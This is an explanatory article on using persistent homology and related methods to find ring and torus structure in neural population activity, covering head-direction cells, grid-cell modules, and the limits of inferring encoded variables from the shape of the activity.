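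Removing sensory input from awake animals gives similar results. *Flexible cue anchoring strategies enable stable head direction coding* reports a ring in blind mice. When the researchers also destroyed the neurons that detect smells, the cells' preferred directions became unstable, but the ring remained. Neither this result nor the REM sleep results show where the attractor is. The thalamus could maintain the ring alone or through connections with other regions, and the SPUD team could not tell which.

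In non-REM sleep, the ring's long bar disappeared from the barcode because the point cloud had become a cone, with its tip near zero activity and its rim close to the waking ring. A cone has no hole, since any loop around it can shrink to the tip. The angle around the cone still corresponded to heading, and the distance from the tip reflected the population's total firing rate. A barcode without a long bar therefore doesn't rule out a circular variable.

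Analyzing activity on the full cone also revealed movements that earlier decoders had missed. Decoders trained on waking data assign every vector to a heading on the waking ring, and in non-REM sleep their output was mostly rapid random drift. On the full cone, the activity alternated between slow wandering and coherent sweeps, which were about eight times as fast as waking movements. The sweeps tended to coincide with bursts of a brain rhythm near 12 cycles per second. The team could make these measurements in only two mice.

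### A circular coordinate and leftover speed

Rybakken and colleagues used persistent cohomology to compute the angle. They included the postsubicular cells, which the SPUD team had set aside, and discarded only neurons that fired less than once every 20 seconds on average. After smoothing the firing rates, they reduced the data to six principal components and the resulting point cloud to 100 representative points. They then computed a circular coordinate from the longest-lived hole and gave each remaining moment the angle of its nearest representative.

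Least-squares smoothing often distorted the angle on these data, because the edges were unevenly spread around the loop. Rybakken and colleagues corrected this by giving more weight to edges that many of the shortest loops pass through.

They then used the decoded angle to choose cells for a second pass. For each neuron they calculated

I = ∫ λ(θ) log₂(λ(θ)/λ) p(θ) dθ,

where λ(θ) is its average firing rate at decoded angle θ, λ is its overall rate and p(θ) is the fraction of time the activity spends at θ. A neuron that fires equally at every angle scores zero. They kept neurons above 0.2 and repeated the procedure, smoothing over 250 milliseconds instead of a second to get a finer angle. This selects head-direction cells without tracking the head, since the angle comes from the first pass.

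The decoded angle matched the tracked heading well. In one session, Rybakken and colleagues found 90 episodes, averaging about two seconds, in which the decoded angle explained the spikes better than the tracked heading did. This comparison has the same built-in bias toward the decoded variable as SPUD's. But the direction of the mismatch depended on where the mouse was in the box, which random drift would not produce. Rybakken and colleagues suggest that the surroundings may distort the mouse's internal sense of direction, that the cells may follow something close to heading, such as gaze, or that the camera tracking may have been inaccurate.

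To look for further variables, they predicted each neuron's spikes from the decoded angle and subtracted the prediction, as Spreemann and colleagues had done in simulations. The remainder had no second hole, but it varied more along one direction than time-shifted versions of the data did, which suggested one more variable. That variable was correlated with both running speed and turning speed, and running speed better explained most of the neurons. After they also subtracted the effects of both speeds, the remainder was close to random.

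Cohomology could not have found running speed, because speed varies along a line and a line has no holes. The researchers found the variable by comparing variances, then identified it as running speed by testing two candidates from the tracking data. Other things that rise when a mouse runs, such as alertness, might also have correlated with the variable. The result doesn't contradict SPUD's finding of a single variable in the thalamus, because the SPUD team also saw extra dimensions in postsubicular cells, related to turning speed and behavioral state.

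### How label-free the ring was

Neither method used measured headings to calculate its angles or began by selecting cells for their tuning. By comparison, *Local origin of excitatory–inhibitory tuning equivalence in a cortical network* recovered a ring in the postsubiculum from cells it had already classified as head-direction cells.

However, the choice of region selected for head-direction cells almost as effectively as a tuning test would have. In the thalamic recordings by Ajabi and colleagues, roughly nine out of ten cells were head-direction cells. The New York laboratory had put electrodes in that nucleus to study the sense of direction. The recordings show that a ring can be recovered when most of the cells encode it, but not that the method would find 20 such cells among thousands with other functions.

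Rubin and colleagues studied a less familiar region, the anterior cingulate cortex, in mice that ran back and forth along a track. Without using the mice's positions, they found that activity during runs lay along a line. Points along this line corresponded to how far the mouse had progressed from one end of the track toward the other, whichever way it was running. They call this variable trajectory phase and describe it as previously unknown. They needed video of the mice to identify it, and because the task was simple, they had few candidates to consider.

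The SPUD team also used measured heading to select data. They showed the ring and the waking decoding for all seven mice, but studied the dynamics only in the three whose decoded angle had a root-mean-square error below 0.5 radians, or 29 degrees. This is a sensible way to exclude recordings with too few cells. If the variable were unknown, an analyst could not calculate this error and would have to judge the quality of each recording from the activity alone.

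Knowledge of the labels could also influence the choice of settings. Rybakken and colleagues chose their noise-reduction parameters "experimentally" and don't say how they judged the results. In some of their recordings, the longest-lived hole was hard to tell from noise. SPUD's decoding changed little with the number of dimensions, so there was less room to tune it toward the expected answer.

Both groups needed the tracked heading to identify the variable, although the angle's movement alone would have given a few hints. Rybakken and colleagues point out that an angle that advanced steadily in one direction would suggest a repeating process. Rubin and colleagues could interpret one mouse's ring by matching it to another's, but this still required measuring the second mouse's heading.

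Grande and Meilă (2026) automate the comparison in *Selecting Interpretable Circular Coordinates from Data*. Their method takes a list of candidate angles from the analyst and selects the smoothest ones that account for the loops in the data. It can explain a loop only if the list includes angles that account for it.

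## The grid-cell torus

Head-direction cells encode an angle, so their joint activity unsurprisingly forms a ring. Models from the 2000s predicted that the activity of a single grid-cell module would lie on a torus, even though grid cells encode position on a floor, which has no holes. Testing this prediction required recording many grid cells at once, because a surface has far more positions to sample than a ring. Gardner and colleagues did this with Neuropixels probes, thin silicon needles lined with recording sites.

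### Why a flat floor gives a torus

A common idealization, which *Hexagons all the way down* also uses, builds a grid cell's firing map by adding three plane waves, each a pattern of parallel stripes. Apart from a constant and an overall scale, cell i fires at position x at the rate

rᵢ(x) = cos(k₁·(x − φᵢ)) + cos(k₂·(x − φᵢ)) + cos(k₃·(x − φᵢ)).

The vectors k₁, k₂ and k₃ have equal length and point 120 degrees apart. They set the spacing and orientation that all cells in the module share. φᵢ is the phase of cell i.

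The peaks of this function form a triangular lattice. Let a and b be the steps from one peak to two adjacent neighbors, 60 degrees apart. Moving the animal by a or by b leaves every cosine in every cell unchanged, so the activity vector is the same at x, x + a and x + b. If we write the position as x = ua + vb, the activity depends only on the fractional parts of u and v. Each fractional part behaves like an angle, because it goes back to 0 on reaching 1, and two independent angles specify a point on a torus.

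The torus can also be built from one rhombus of floor with sides a and b. An animal that walks off one edge produces the same activity as an animal entering at the opposite edge, so opposite edges can be glued together, which makes a torus. A box 1.5 meters square has the area of about seven such rhombuses for a module with a spacing of 60 centimeters, and fewer than two for a module with a spacing of 120 centimeters. If the spacing were much larger than the box, the animal would visit only a patch of the torus, and the set of activity patterns would have no holes.

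The grid-cell torus therefore comes from the code, not from the space it encodes. In other cells, a torus can come from the encoded variable. Gardner and colleagues point out that the pitch and azimuth of a bat's head together span a torus, so cells that encode both would have toroidal activity even without a repeating code.

Each cosine in the formula expands into cos(k·x)cos(k·φᵢ) + sin(k·x)sin(k·φᵢ), so every cell's rate is a weighted sum of the same six functions of position, a cosine and a sine for each of the three waves. The idealized activity vectors therefore lie in a six-dimensional subspace, however many cells we record.

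### From 7,671 units to 1,200 points

Gardner and colleagues recorded 7,671 units in three rats, from the medial entorhinal cortex and the neighboring parasubiculum. The rats searched for crumbs in an open box 1.5 meters square, ran for chocolate milk on a raised track shaped like a wagon wheel, and slept. Rat R had three grid-cell modules (R1 to R3), rat Q had two (Q1 and Q2) and rat S had one (S1). Without its conjunctive cells, each module had between 65 and 165 "pure" grid cells. Counting each module in each condition separately gave 27 datasets, and all of them went through the same steps:

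1. Smooth each cell's spikes over about 50 milliseconds (25 in slow-wave sleep) and take an activity vector every 50 milliseconds. Discard waking moments when the rat was slow or still.
2. Keep the 15,000 vectors with the highest average firing rate.
3. Put all cells on the same scale, so that the busiest do not dominate, and project the vectors onto their first six principal components.
4. Reduce the cloud to 1,200 points, favoring points with many close neighbors.
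5. Compute the barcode modulo 47.
6. Accept only bars that outlast every bar of the same dimension in 1,000 scrambled copies of the data.

Using an odd prime rules out a Klein bottle, and other primes gave the same Betti numbers.

The researchers then used the smoothing method described earlier to turn the two longest-lived loops into two circular coordinates. This gave each of the 1,200 points two angles, which they used to find each cell's preferred firing position on the torus. They estimated the position on the torus at any other moment by averaging the cells' preferred positions, weighted by how active each cell was.

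### Awake and asleep

In the open box, all six modules had the barcode of a torus. The wagon-wheel track was a harder test because it distorts the grid, and individual cells' firing maps lost much of their regularity there. The torus remained in all six modules, and nearly every cell still fired at a single spot on it. When the researchers computed a separate torus for each environment and aligned the two, a cell's preferred spot moved by 31.5 degrees on average, compared with 136 degrees when they matched cells at random. When they used one torus for both environments, it moved by only 16 degrees. The track therefore seems to change how the floor maps onto the torus, but not the torus itself.

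The torus also appeared in five of the six modules during REM sleep and in four during slow-wave sleep, and cells kept roughly the same positions on it. S1 showed no torus in either kind of sleep, perhaps because it had only 72 usable cells. R1 showed none in slow-wave sleep when all 111 of its pure grid cells were included. Gardner and colleagues then sorted the cells by spike timing and found a torus in the 69 that tended to fire in bursts. Most conjunctive cells belonged to another class, which fired in time with the theta rhythm, and in R1 and S1 this class produced a loop that corresponded to heading. The R1 result is plausible, but it came from a search for the reason the torus was missing, so it is weaker evidence than the tori found without sorting the cells.

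Position on the torus usually predicted a cell's firing better than the rat's tracked position did. Each spike carried more information about position on the torus than about position on the floor in five of the six modules in the box and four of the six on the track. A statistical model of each cell's spike counts also fitted better with torus position in five of the six modules in both the box and the track. Similar comparisons for the head-direction ring gave the decoded angle an advantage, because it was decoded from the same spikes used to test it. Gardner and colleagues removed most of this advantage by leaving the cell being tested out of the decoding and by using torus coordinates fitted in the other environment. They also added noise to the torus coordinates to match the camera's error. The torus position was still decoded from other cells' activity at the same moment, so it would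 include any mistake the rat was making about where it was.

### A stricter test of the shape

*How high is `high'?* (2025) re-created the analysis and also obtained Betti numbers of (1,2,1). But two circles joined to a hollow sphere have these numbers too. Ivshina, Anikeeva and Zhou (2025), in *Doughnut or Mickey Mouse?*, applied a test that separates the two shapes. It uses the cup product, which combines two cocycles α and β into a number for each triangle:

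(α ⌣ β)(abc) = α(ab) · β(bc).

The product for the two loops is nontrivial on a torus, meaning no choice of edge numbers can cancel it, but trivial on the joined shape, because the two angles never vary together there. The test also requires the loops and the cavity to exist at the same scale.

Ivshina and colleagues confirmed a torus in 17 of the 27 datasets, whereas the original criterion identified one in 24.

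| Condition | Datasets | Torus by barcode | Torus by cup product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open box | 9 | 9 | 8 |
| Wagon-wheel track | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| REM sleep | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| Slow-wave sleep | 6 | 4 | 3 |

In two of the failures, R1 on the track and R3 on its second day in the box, the cavity appeared only after the longest loop had closed. The other failures had noisy barcodes, which Ivshina and colleagues attribute to small numbers of cells, mixed cell types or the reduction of each point cloud to 500 points. These failures are not evidence for a different shape. However, the stricter test confirmed a torus in 12 of 15 waking datasets but only 5 of 12 sleep datasets, and the case for an attractor relies heavily on the sleep data.

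### From the torus back to the floor

A point on the torus shows where the rat is within a rhombus, but not which rhombus it is in. The rat's movements are easier to recover, because an angle that goes from 350 degrees to 10 degrees within a fraction of a second has almost certainly advanced by 20 degrees, not retreated by 340. Adding up these small changes unrolls the path on the torus into a path on a plane. Mathematicians call this path lifting, and Yao and Yoon (2025) applied it to module R1 in *Topological decoding of grid cell activity via path lifting to covering spaces*.

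Over 40-second stretches, the unrolled paths resembled the rat's real ones. Their mean error was 0.120, against 0.288 for paths paired with the wrong stretch of the recording. Over the whole session, the reconstruction had the wrong shape. The method is prone to this because one misjudged crossing shifts the rest of the path by a lattice step. The method also worked on 44 grid cells from mice on a 320-centimeter virtual track, with a median error of 3.6 percent over 617 runs.

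The decoding used no position data, but the recovered path matches the real one only up to an affine transformation, so it may be shifted, rotated, stretched or slanted. Yao and Yoon needed the rat's tracked path to undo this transformation. Without the tracked path, a single module gives the approximate shape of the rat's recent path, but not its location in the box or its length in centimeters.

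### Where position entered the analysis

The method relies on labels most in its choice of cells. Gardner and colleagues chose cells whose firing repeated across the floor, and a torus follows almost automatically from that. Di Sarra, Jha and Roudi (2025) observe in *The role of oscillations in grid cells’ toroidal topology* that activity vectors built from regular, matching firing maps should have toroidal topology if there are enough cells and data. The open-box result does show that real cells are regular enough, and their noise low enough, for the torus to be visible. But the track and sleep results are more informative, because the cells were selected using maps from the box. *Uncovering 2-D toroidal representations in grid cell ensemble activity during 1-D behavior* later found tori in mice running on a wheel, using methods that can identify groups of cells from their activity.

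The analysis used tracking data for the rule that sleep required at least two minutes without movement, as well as for the speed threshold. Keeping the 15,000 most active vectors needed no tracking data, but the choice was important, because the barcodes looked much less like that of a torus when di Sarra and colleagues took the same number of vectors at random.

The barcode and the two angles came from neural activity alone, but the decision to keep six principal components also drew on other information. One argument for six was that a model based on the rat's position explained little of the variation in later components. Another was that two loops stood out most clearly from the third with about six components, which amounts to choosing the setting that best shows the expected answer. The idealized formula gives an independent reason to choose six, but it assumes that the cells are grid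 cells.

The researchers used position data again to interpret the angles. They plotted each angle over the floor of the box and fitted waves to the result. The two angles increase along directions 60 degrees apart, as they must in a triangular lattice. But the torus is a less convincing case of discovery than the thalamic ring because of how the cells were selected.

### What keeps the activity on the torus

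Gardner and colleagues attribute the torus to a continuous attractor network. In models of such networks, we can picture the cells arranged by phase on a sheet whose opposite edges are joined. Nearby cells excite each other, or at least inhibit each other less than distant cells do, so the activity settles into a single bump. Signals about the animal's speed and direction move the bump around the sheet. Because the connections determine which cells can be active together, the torus should persist when the animal's surroundings or sensory input change.

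In feedforward models, each cell instead learns its grid from inputs that already depend on location, such as those from place cells. A cell strengthens the inputs that are active when it fires, and fatigue then silences it for a while. Over many trips around the box, this can produce regularly spaced firing fields. The activity of a group of these cells will also form a torus if their grids have the same spacing and orientation.

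The two accounts predict different results during sleep. The correlations among place cells change between waking and sleep, so if grid cells took their pattern from place cells, they should not keep the same positions on the torus. The grid cells did keep their positions, which Gardner and colleagues say only attractor models predict. They accept that feedforward mechanisms may also operate, and leave open what kind of wiring the attractor has.

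#### Rings and stripes that produce a torus

Benas, Fernandez and Kropff (2024), in *Modeled grid cells aligned by a flexible attractor*, showed by simulation that a toroidal attractor need not have toroidal wiring. They let 100 model cells learn grids from 225 place-like inputs and varied only the connections among these cells. The connections formed a torus, a ring or an open stripe, or were absent. They ran each version 100 times.

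Toroidal, ring and stripe wiring all gave the cells a common spacing and orientation. The activity had the Betti numbers of a torus in 76 runs with toroidal wiring and 82 with ring wiring, and the average barcode for stripe wiring was also that of a torus. Without connections between the cells, the grids did not line up and the activity resembled a sheet with an edge. A ring can organize a two-dimensional map because the spatial inputs also help organize it. One trip around the ring of cells corresponds to a path across the floor that ends either where it began or at an equivalent point elsewhere in the lattice.

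The standard analysis, which treats each moment in time as a point, cannot distinguish the three kinds of wiring. Benas and colleagues could recover the wiring by treating each cell as a point instead, and two cells as close if their firing maps were similar. The cloud of cells had a single loop in 86 of the 100 ring simulations and no loop in 97 of the 100 stripe simulations. This method requires firing maps, and therefore measured positions.

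These simulated animals were always awake and receiving spatial input, so it is unclear whether a ring could keep the activity on a torus during sleep. The simulations still support part of the attractor account, because the grids did not align without some connections among the cells.

#### Rhythms and the timing of spikes

Di Sarra and colleagues posed a more direct challenge when they reanalyzed the open-box recordings. They replaced the yes-or-no test with a degree of toroidality between 0 and 1. To calculate it, they paired the bars of a barcode with those of an idealized torus so that the largest mismatch was as small as possible, then rescaled that mismatch and subtracted it from 1. They scored loops and cavities separately. With pure grid cells, most modules scored above 0.6 on both. R3 on its second day scored 0.45 and 0.56, and was also the only open-box dataset to fail the cup-product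 test. Adding the conjunctive cells to R1 on its first day lowered its loop score from 0.75 to 0.23.

They then shifted each spike in time by a random amount. With a typical shift of 125 milliseconds, the scores for R3 on its first day barely changed, from 0.79 and 0.80 to 0.73 and 0.75. The torus disappeared once the typical shift reached a critical size, which ranged from 103 milliseconds in R1 to 484 in R3. The cells' firing maps stayed about as hexagonal as before, even at shifts well beyond the critical size. At 750 milliseconds the torus in R3 was gone, although the rat would have moved only about 12 centimeters in that time, a tenth of the 121-centimeter grid spacing.

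Hexagonal maps therefore don't guarantee that the torus is detectable. A map averages a whole session, so misplaced spikes largely cancel out, but an activity vector covers only a fraction of a second and depends on which cells fire together in that time. The critical shifts are close to the periods of two brain rhythms, theta (about 125 milliseconds) and the slower eta (about 250), and far shorter than the several seconds a rat takes to move between firing fields. Di Sarra and colleagues concluded that these rhythms are crucial to the torus.

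To test this, they simulated 75 cells with hexagonal firing maps and no connections. The barcodes resembled the real ones when the cells shared rhythms at 4 and 8 cycles per second, but usually did not without the rhythms, even though the maps were perfect. The rhythmic version tolerated shifts in the firing fields of up to 10 to 15 percent of the grid spacing. This helps explain how real modules can produce a torus even though their cells differ somewhat in spacing and orientation, as *Robust variability of grid cell properties within individual grid modules* found in the same recordings.

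Part of the effect seems to come from selecting the busiest moments. In cells without a rhythm, these are mostly moments when several cells fire extra spikes by chance. In rhythmic cells, they tend to fall at the peaks of the rhythm, when the cells whose fields contain the rat fire together. Choosing moments at random weakened the torus in the real data and in the rhythmic simulations, but strengthened it in the simulations without rhythms. So the rhythms may affect how easily this pipeline finds the torus more than they affect whether the cells' underlying firing rates have that shape.

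Di Sarra and colleagues argue that their results fit feedforward models better than attractor models, because the simulated cells had no connections and still produced a torus. However, they gave the cells a common spacing and orientation, whereas in the flexible-attractor simulations the connections produced this alignment. The simulated firing also followed the rat's actual path, which is absent during sleep. Di Sarra and colleagues limit their conclusions to the open box and note that the circular parts of the wagon-wheel track could themselves add loops to the activity.

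#### Tori before exploration

Recordings from young rats provide evidence that doesn't depend on sleep. *Toroidal topology of grid-cell activity precedes spatial navigation during development* (Guardamagna, Hermansen and colleagues, 2026) reports tori in the neural activity of the medial entorhinal cortex in ten-day-old pups, whose eyes and ears had not opened and who could not yet walk on four legs. Rings appeared a day earlier. The pups began to explore at around 15 days, and the grid cells' firing fields became stable and periodic by three weeks.

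This order counts against any account in which grid cells need experience of places to acquire toroidal activity. It also counts against a suggestion by Gardner and colleagues that feedforward mechanisms might dominate early in development, before connections among the grid cells mature, because the tori appeared just as inhibitory connections were increasing. Theta can't be essential for toroidal activity, since the toroidal groups of cells began to follow it only at about 14 days, according to *Dynamics of ring and torus manifolds in development* (Guardamagna, 2026). Another rhythm could still have a similar role, because a single rhythm of any tested frequency was enough in simulations by di Sarra and colleagues.

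The tori found in pups don't establish that the wiring itself is toroidal. But in simulation, ring or stripe wiring produced a torus only with spatial inputs. With such wiring, a pup that has never explored would need another source for the torus's second dimension.

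## When a shape identifies a variable and when it does not

A torus in a rat pup's entorhinal cortex points to future grid cells because theorists had predicted that shape and recordings from adult rats had confirmed it. The same barcode from an unfamiliar network would be much weaker evidence about what the network encodes. Getting from a shape to a variable takes five assumptions:

1. The recorded units mainly encode one variable.
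2. The recording covers all of that variable's values.
3. The activity manifold has the same dimension and the same holes as the variable.
4. The analysis can distinguish those holes from noise.
5. Few plausible variables have that shape.

All five were reasonable for heading in the thalamus, where most cells encode it and decades of earlier work had made it the obvious candidate, but each can fail elsewhere.

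Kang and colleagues could test several of these assumptions because they simulated the cells and knew the right answer. They took 1,000 seconds of a real rat's path around a circular enclosure 1.8 meters across and calculated how idealized cells of several kinds would fire along it. They counted a trial with grid cells as a success if the largest-gap rule gave exactly two loops.

### Populations that encode several things

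When a recording includes both grid cells and head-direction cells, the activity vector depends on the two torus angles and the heading. If the animal faces every direction at every point of the lattice, these three angles vary independently and the activity lies on a 3-torus. Each point on this product shape combines a point on the grid-cell torus with a point on the head-direction ring.

Kang and colleagues found the 3-torus only when neither kind of cell greatly outnumbered the other. Otherwise the barcode showed only the shape of the larger group, because the squared distance between two activity vectors is a sum over all the cells. If 200 cells encode position and 10 encode heading, even a half turn of the head barely moves the point, so the heading loop is small and its bar is short. Mixing grid cells with conjunctive cells from the same module should also give a 3-torus. Finding it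 reliably took at least 240 cells, about 120 of them conjunctive, and the search failed when grid cells outnumbered conjunctive cells by more than about 1.5 to 1.

Conjunctive cells produce a 3-torus by themselves, so even a clear 3-torus in the barcode doesn't show whether each cell combines position with heading or one group of cells encodes position and another encodes heading.

Cells without periodic tuning did less damage. The grid cells' torus reliably appeared as long as cells with irregular spatial tuning, or with random activity, were less than twice as numerous as the grid cells. The torus also appeared about as often as before when Kang and colleagues replaced each cell with a random weighted sum of several grid cells, even though the sums had no recognizable firing pattern on the floor. Random sums roughly preserve the distances between activity vectors, and the barcode depends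 only on those distances. This is encouraging for artificial networks, whose individual units often have no clear meaning, although every cell in these sums belonged to the same module.

The choice of cells can change the shape even when the stimulus stays the same. *Topological structure of population activity in mouse visual cortex* reanalyzed recordings of up to 50,000 neurons in mice that were looking at images rotated to random angles. All the neurons together gave a ring for almost every type of image. The researchers then sorted the neurons by their tuning curves:

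| Group | Angles that produce strong firing | Usual shape |
|---|---|---|
| Direction cells | One angle | Ring |
| Orientation cells | Two angles, 180 degrees apart | Ring |
| Double-direction cells | Angles 90 degrees apart | No holes |
| Untuned cells | None in particular | No holes |

Double-direction cells should form a ring too, but strongly tuned ones were rare. In one mouse, only 45 cells met the criteria, compared with 3,003 direction cells. When the analysis used the 100 most extreme cells of this type instead, a ring appeared in 14 datasets. Someone who recorded only the last two groups might have concluded that this part of the brain doesn't encode a circular variable. Sorting the cells required knowing the angle of every image.

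### Values that never occur

A shape can include only the states that the animal visits. In *Distinct manifold encoding of navigational information in the subiculum and hippocampus*, Nakai, Kitanishi and Mizuseki (2024) recorded from the hippocampus and the neighboring subiculum while rats ran up the central stem of a figure-8 maze, turned left or right, and returned to the start. The activity in both regions also formed a figure 8, and the barcodes had two to three loops on average. A rat that never turned left would have produced only one of the two main loops, and the barcode would not have shown that the other was missing.

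When the rats explored an open box instead, activity in the same regions formed a square sheet. The loops therefore came from the maze's layout and don't show that the circuit has a built-in ring. Rubin and colleagues similarly warn about holes that correspond to places an animal cannot cross. They consider a shape better evidence about the circuit when it persists without matching structure in the animal's behavior, as the head-direction ring does during sleep.

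The recording has to cover the activity manifold, but it doesn't have to include every behavior. On an open floor, a rat that only turned right would still face every direction, and the activity of its head-direction cells would still form a complete ring. Similarly, the mice in *Uncovering 2-D toroidal representations in grid cell ensemble activity during 1-D behavior* ran on a wheel, and the decoded paths mostly crossed the torus in one direction. A straight path at an angle to the lattice can still cover the torus, because it can return along a different line each time it wraps around.

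However, an animal can explore an entire room without covering the manifold. For this reason, the torus disappeared in simulations by Kang and colleagues when the grid spacing exceeded the size of the enclosure.

Coverage is harder with two variables because the recording also has to include their combinations. Two grid modules with different spacings should together produce a 4-torus, which has four independent loops. Kang and colleagues could not reliably find it at first, even though the rat's path covered each module's torus well, because the enclosure held too few rhombuses for the two lattices to line up in many different ways. They found the 4-torus after shrinking both lattices to a quarter of their size. The same problem would arise with any two variables that tend to change together, such as an agent's progress through a task and the time elapsed.

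Gaps between sampled values matter too. A turning head passes through every heading, but an experimenter who shows separate images chooses which angles to show. According to the visual-cortex study, an earlier analysis of drifting gratings used only eight directions and found many complicated shapes as well as rings. On a perfect circle, a loop through eight equally spaced points has a death scale only 2.4 times its birth scale, while with 60 points the ratio is 16.5. In the mouse recordings, the researchers needed more than 60 angles to identify the ring with confidence.

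### Codes that change the shape

Even with one variable and full coverage, the activity need not have the variable's shape. For example, when an animal moves across a flat floor, the activity of its grid cells lies on a torus. An analyst who found this torus without knowing about grid cells would probably look for two angles and might not think to try location.

Place cell activity keeps the shape of the floor, but an open floor has no holes. We would therefore expect a barcode without long bars whether the cells encode position in a box, running speed, or nothing at all.

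Estimating the dimension of the activity does not identify the variables either. Nakai and colleagues estimated it by counting neighboring points, as the SPUD team had done. The floor of the open box has two dimensions, but the activity had about 3.6 in the hippocampus and 5.8 in the subiculum. Some of the extra dimensions probably come from variables other than position. In the maze, the researchers could also decode the rats' running speed and, while the rats waited in the start box, which way they would turn next. They needed labels to train these decoders.

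*MARBLE*, which introduces a machine-learning method for describing how activity flows over a manifold, reports that some neuroscientists doubt the manifold's geometry is informative in itself. They think that it merely reflects how an underlying process happens to map onto a particular set of neurons, and that this mapping changes over time and between individuals. This is a stronger objection to methods that rely on exact distances than to methods that count holes, because a ring keeps its hole when it bends or stretches.

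### Holes hidden by noise

With ideal simulated grid cells, Kang and colleagues needed about 20 cells and 100 seconds of data to find the torus reliably. They needed about 80 cells when they added random variation to the spike counts at the level typically seen in the cortex, where the variance of a neuron's spike count is 0.5 to 1.5 times its mean. They caution that real recordings may require substantially more. Gardner and colleagues recorded 65 to 165 pure grid cells per module, so most of their recordings were not far above the simulated minimum.

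More cells also made up for smaller firing fields, which leave more of the lattice uncovered, but not for large irregularities in the cells' tuning. Kang and colleagues moved individual firing fields out of place, varied their shape and strength, and gave different cells slightly different lattices. Small irregularities only raised the number of cells required. Beyond a critical level, the torus disappeared however many cells they added, because each new cell contributed more variation of its own than evidence of the shared shape. An analyst who doesn't know what the cells encode has no tuning curves to check for this problem and could mistake it for too small a recording.

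Detecting the ring reliably in the visual cortex required far more neurons, about 1,000, and a suitable measure of distance. With straight-line distances, most datasets appeared to have more than three loops.

Sharp tuning makes straight-line distances misleading. If two angles activate entirely different cells, their activity vectors are about equally far apart whether the angles differ by 90 degrees or 180. Once the scale r reaches that distance, points all around the ring join at almost the same time and fill the loop. Geodesic distance, the length of the shortest route that stays on the manifold, is a better measure. *Neural manifold analysis of brain circuit dynamics in health and disease* (Mitchell-Heggs, Prado and colleagues, 2022) describes how Isomap approximates this distance by linking each point to its nearest neighbors and adding up the link lengths along the shortest path between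 two points. For the 12-point circle, this raises the loop's death scale from 1.73 to 2.07, or from 3.35 to 4 times its birth scale. The gain is much larger for a ring that bends through thousands of dimensions.

The researchers had a sound reason to prefer geodesic distance, but they also knew the stimulus was an angle and expected a ring. An analyst without this knowledge would have one method that yields a ring and another that yields several loops, and would need some other way to choose between them.

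### Different variables with the same shape

Direction cells and orientation cells both form rings with similar barcodes, but the rings represent different angles. As an image turns through 360 degrees, the activity of direction cells goes around their ring once. Orientation cells respond in the same way to angles 180 degrees apart, so their activity goes around twice.

The researchers distinguished the direction cells' ring from the orientation cells' ring by keeping only the images with angles below 180 degrees. The direction cells' ring opened into an arc, while the orientation cells' ring usually stayed closed. They also used linear regression to predict the angle from each group's activity. Treating opposite angles as equal improved the prediction for orientation cells and worsened it for the other groups. Both tests use the known angle of each image.

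Lines are just as ambiguous. Rubin and colleagues recorded from the hippocampus and the anterior cingulate cortex while mice ran back and forth on the same kind of track. During runs in one direction, activity in each region lay along a line. In the hippocampus the line represented position, with separate patterns for leftward and rightward runs, whereas in the cingulate cortex it represented trajectory phase, regardless of running direction.

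Rubin and colleagues trained a decoder on runs in one direction and tested it on runs in the other. The decoder worked for the cingulate cortex but not for the hippocampus. They also had to rule out other variables that change steadily during a run. Trajectory phase explained 67 percent of the variance in cingulate activity, compared with 48 percent for elapsed time and 40 percent for speed and acceleration together. Counting holes could not have separated these variables, because they all vary along a line or a flat sheet.

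What a shape represents can also change during an experiment. *Grid cells accurately track movement during path integration-based navigation* describes a task in which animals had to track their position by adding up their own movements. The grid pattern was at first anchored to the room, then shifted, without rotating, so that it was anchored to a lever. Shifting every cell's lattice by the same amount leaves the relations between the cells unchanged, so we would expect the torus to stay the same, but a given point on it to correspond to different places in the room after the shift.

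A shape therefore narrows the list of candidate variables but does not identify one. A match between the decoded values and a measured variable is much stronger evidence. In noise-free simulations, Kang and colleagues unrolled the path on the torus and fitted it to the rat's real path by shifting, rotating, reflecting and scaling it. In almost every trial, the average error was below 4 centimeters in an enclosure 180 centimeters across. Many shapes have two loops, but one unrelated to location would be very unlikely to reproduce the rat's path that closely.

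### Decoding without holes

Position in a box and progress along a track can be decoded without labels, even though their barcodes are empty. One way is to use the order in which activity patterns occur. Rubin and colleagues took hippocampal activity during runs in one direction, divided the points along the line into small clusters, and arranged the clusters by which tended to follow which. The sequence gave the mouse's position on the track, but they needed the tracking data to tell which end was which.

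Manifold Inference from Neural Dynamics (MIND) uses time in a similar way when there are several dimensions. *Neural population geometry* (Chung and Abbott, 2021) explains that MIND defines the distance between nearby states by the probability of moving from one to the other. Two activity vectors count as close if one is likely to follow the other, even if the cells' firing rates differ considerably. For example, if a point wanders at random, the probability density of a step of length d is proportional to exp(−d²/2σ²), where σ is the typical step size. The negative logarithm of this density is d²/2σ² plus a constant, so subtracting the constant and taking the square root gives a value proportional to d.

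The best-known application of MIND tested whether the hippocampus encodes something more abstract than location. Seven mice ran down the stem of a virtual T-maze while towers appeared at random on the left and right walls. They received a reward for turning toward the side with more towers, so they had to remember the evidence, the running difference between the two counts. By MIND's estimate, about four to six variables described the hippocampal activity well. In an easier version, with towers on one side only, the estimate was about four.

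Position and accumulated evidence both changed smoothly across the manifold, and 29 percent of the recorded neurons carried significant information about the combination of the two. Northwestern University's *Hippocampus Creates ‘Shapes of Knowledge’* presents this as a sign that the hippocampus maps abstract knowledge as well as physical space.

To check whether the neural manifold only reflected what the mice saw, the researchers also applied MIND to the video of the virtual maze. The video manifold showed a smooth gradient of brightness but no trace of accumulated evidence, which requires memory. The neural manifold showed accumulated evidence but no smooth gradient of brightness. The mice's gradual turning toward the side they favored did not fully explain the apparent evidence signal either, because view angle and evidence together predicted position on the manifold better than view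 angle and shuffled evidence did.

MIND found the manifold without labels, but the researchers showed that it represented evidence by coloring its points according to that variable, which they had designed the task around. The manifold also had more dimensions than the two main variables account for. Adding running speed to position improved predictions of where the activity was on the manifold, while adding elapsed time did not. Other, untested variables could also contribute.

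#### Comparing candidate shapes

Another approach is to propose several shapes and see which one best predicts the activity. Jensen, Kao and colleagues (2020), in *Manifold GPLVMs for discovering non-Euclidean latent structure in neural data*, assume that at each moment j the brain is in some hidden state gⱼ on a chosen shape, and that neuron i responds with activity

yᵢⱼ = fᵢ(gⱼ) + noise.

The model has to infer both the hidden states and the tuning curves fᵢ from the activity alone. This would be hopeless if the curves could take any form, so the model assumes that they are smooth. It does this with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over curves that specifies how strongly a curve's values at two points are related. On a ring, the covariance between a neuron's average responses at angles θ and θ′ is

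k(θ, θ′) = α² exp(−(1 − cos(θ − θ′))/ℓ²),

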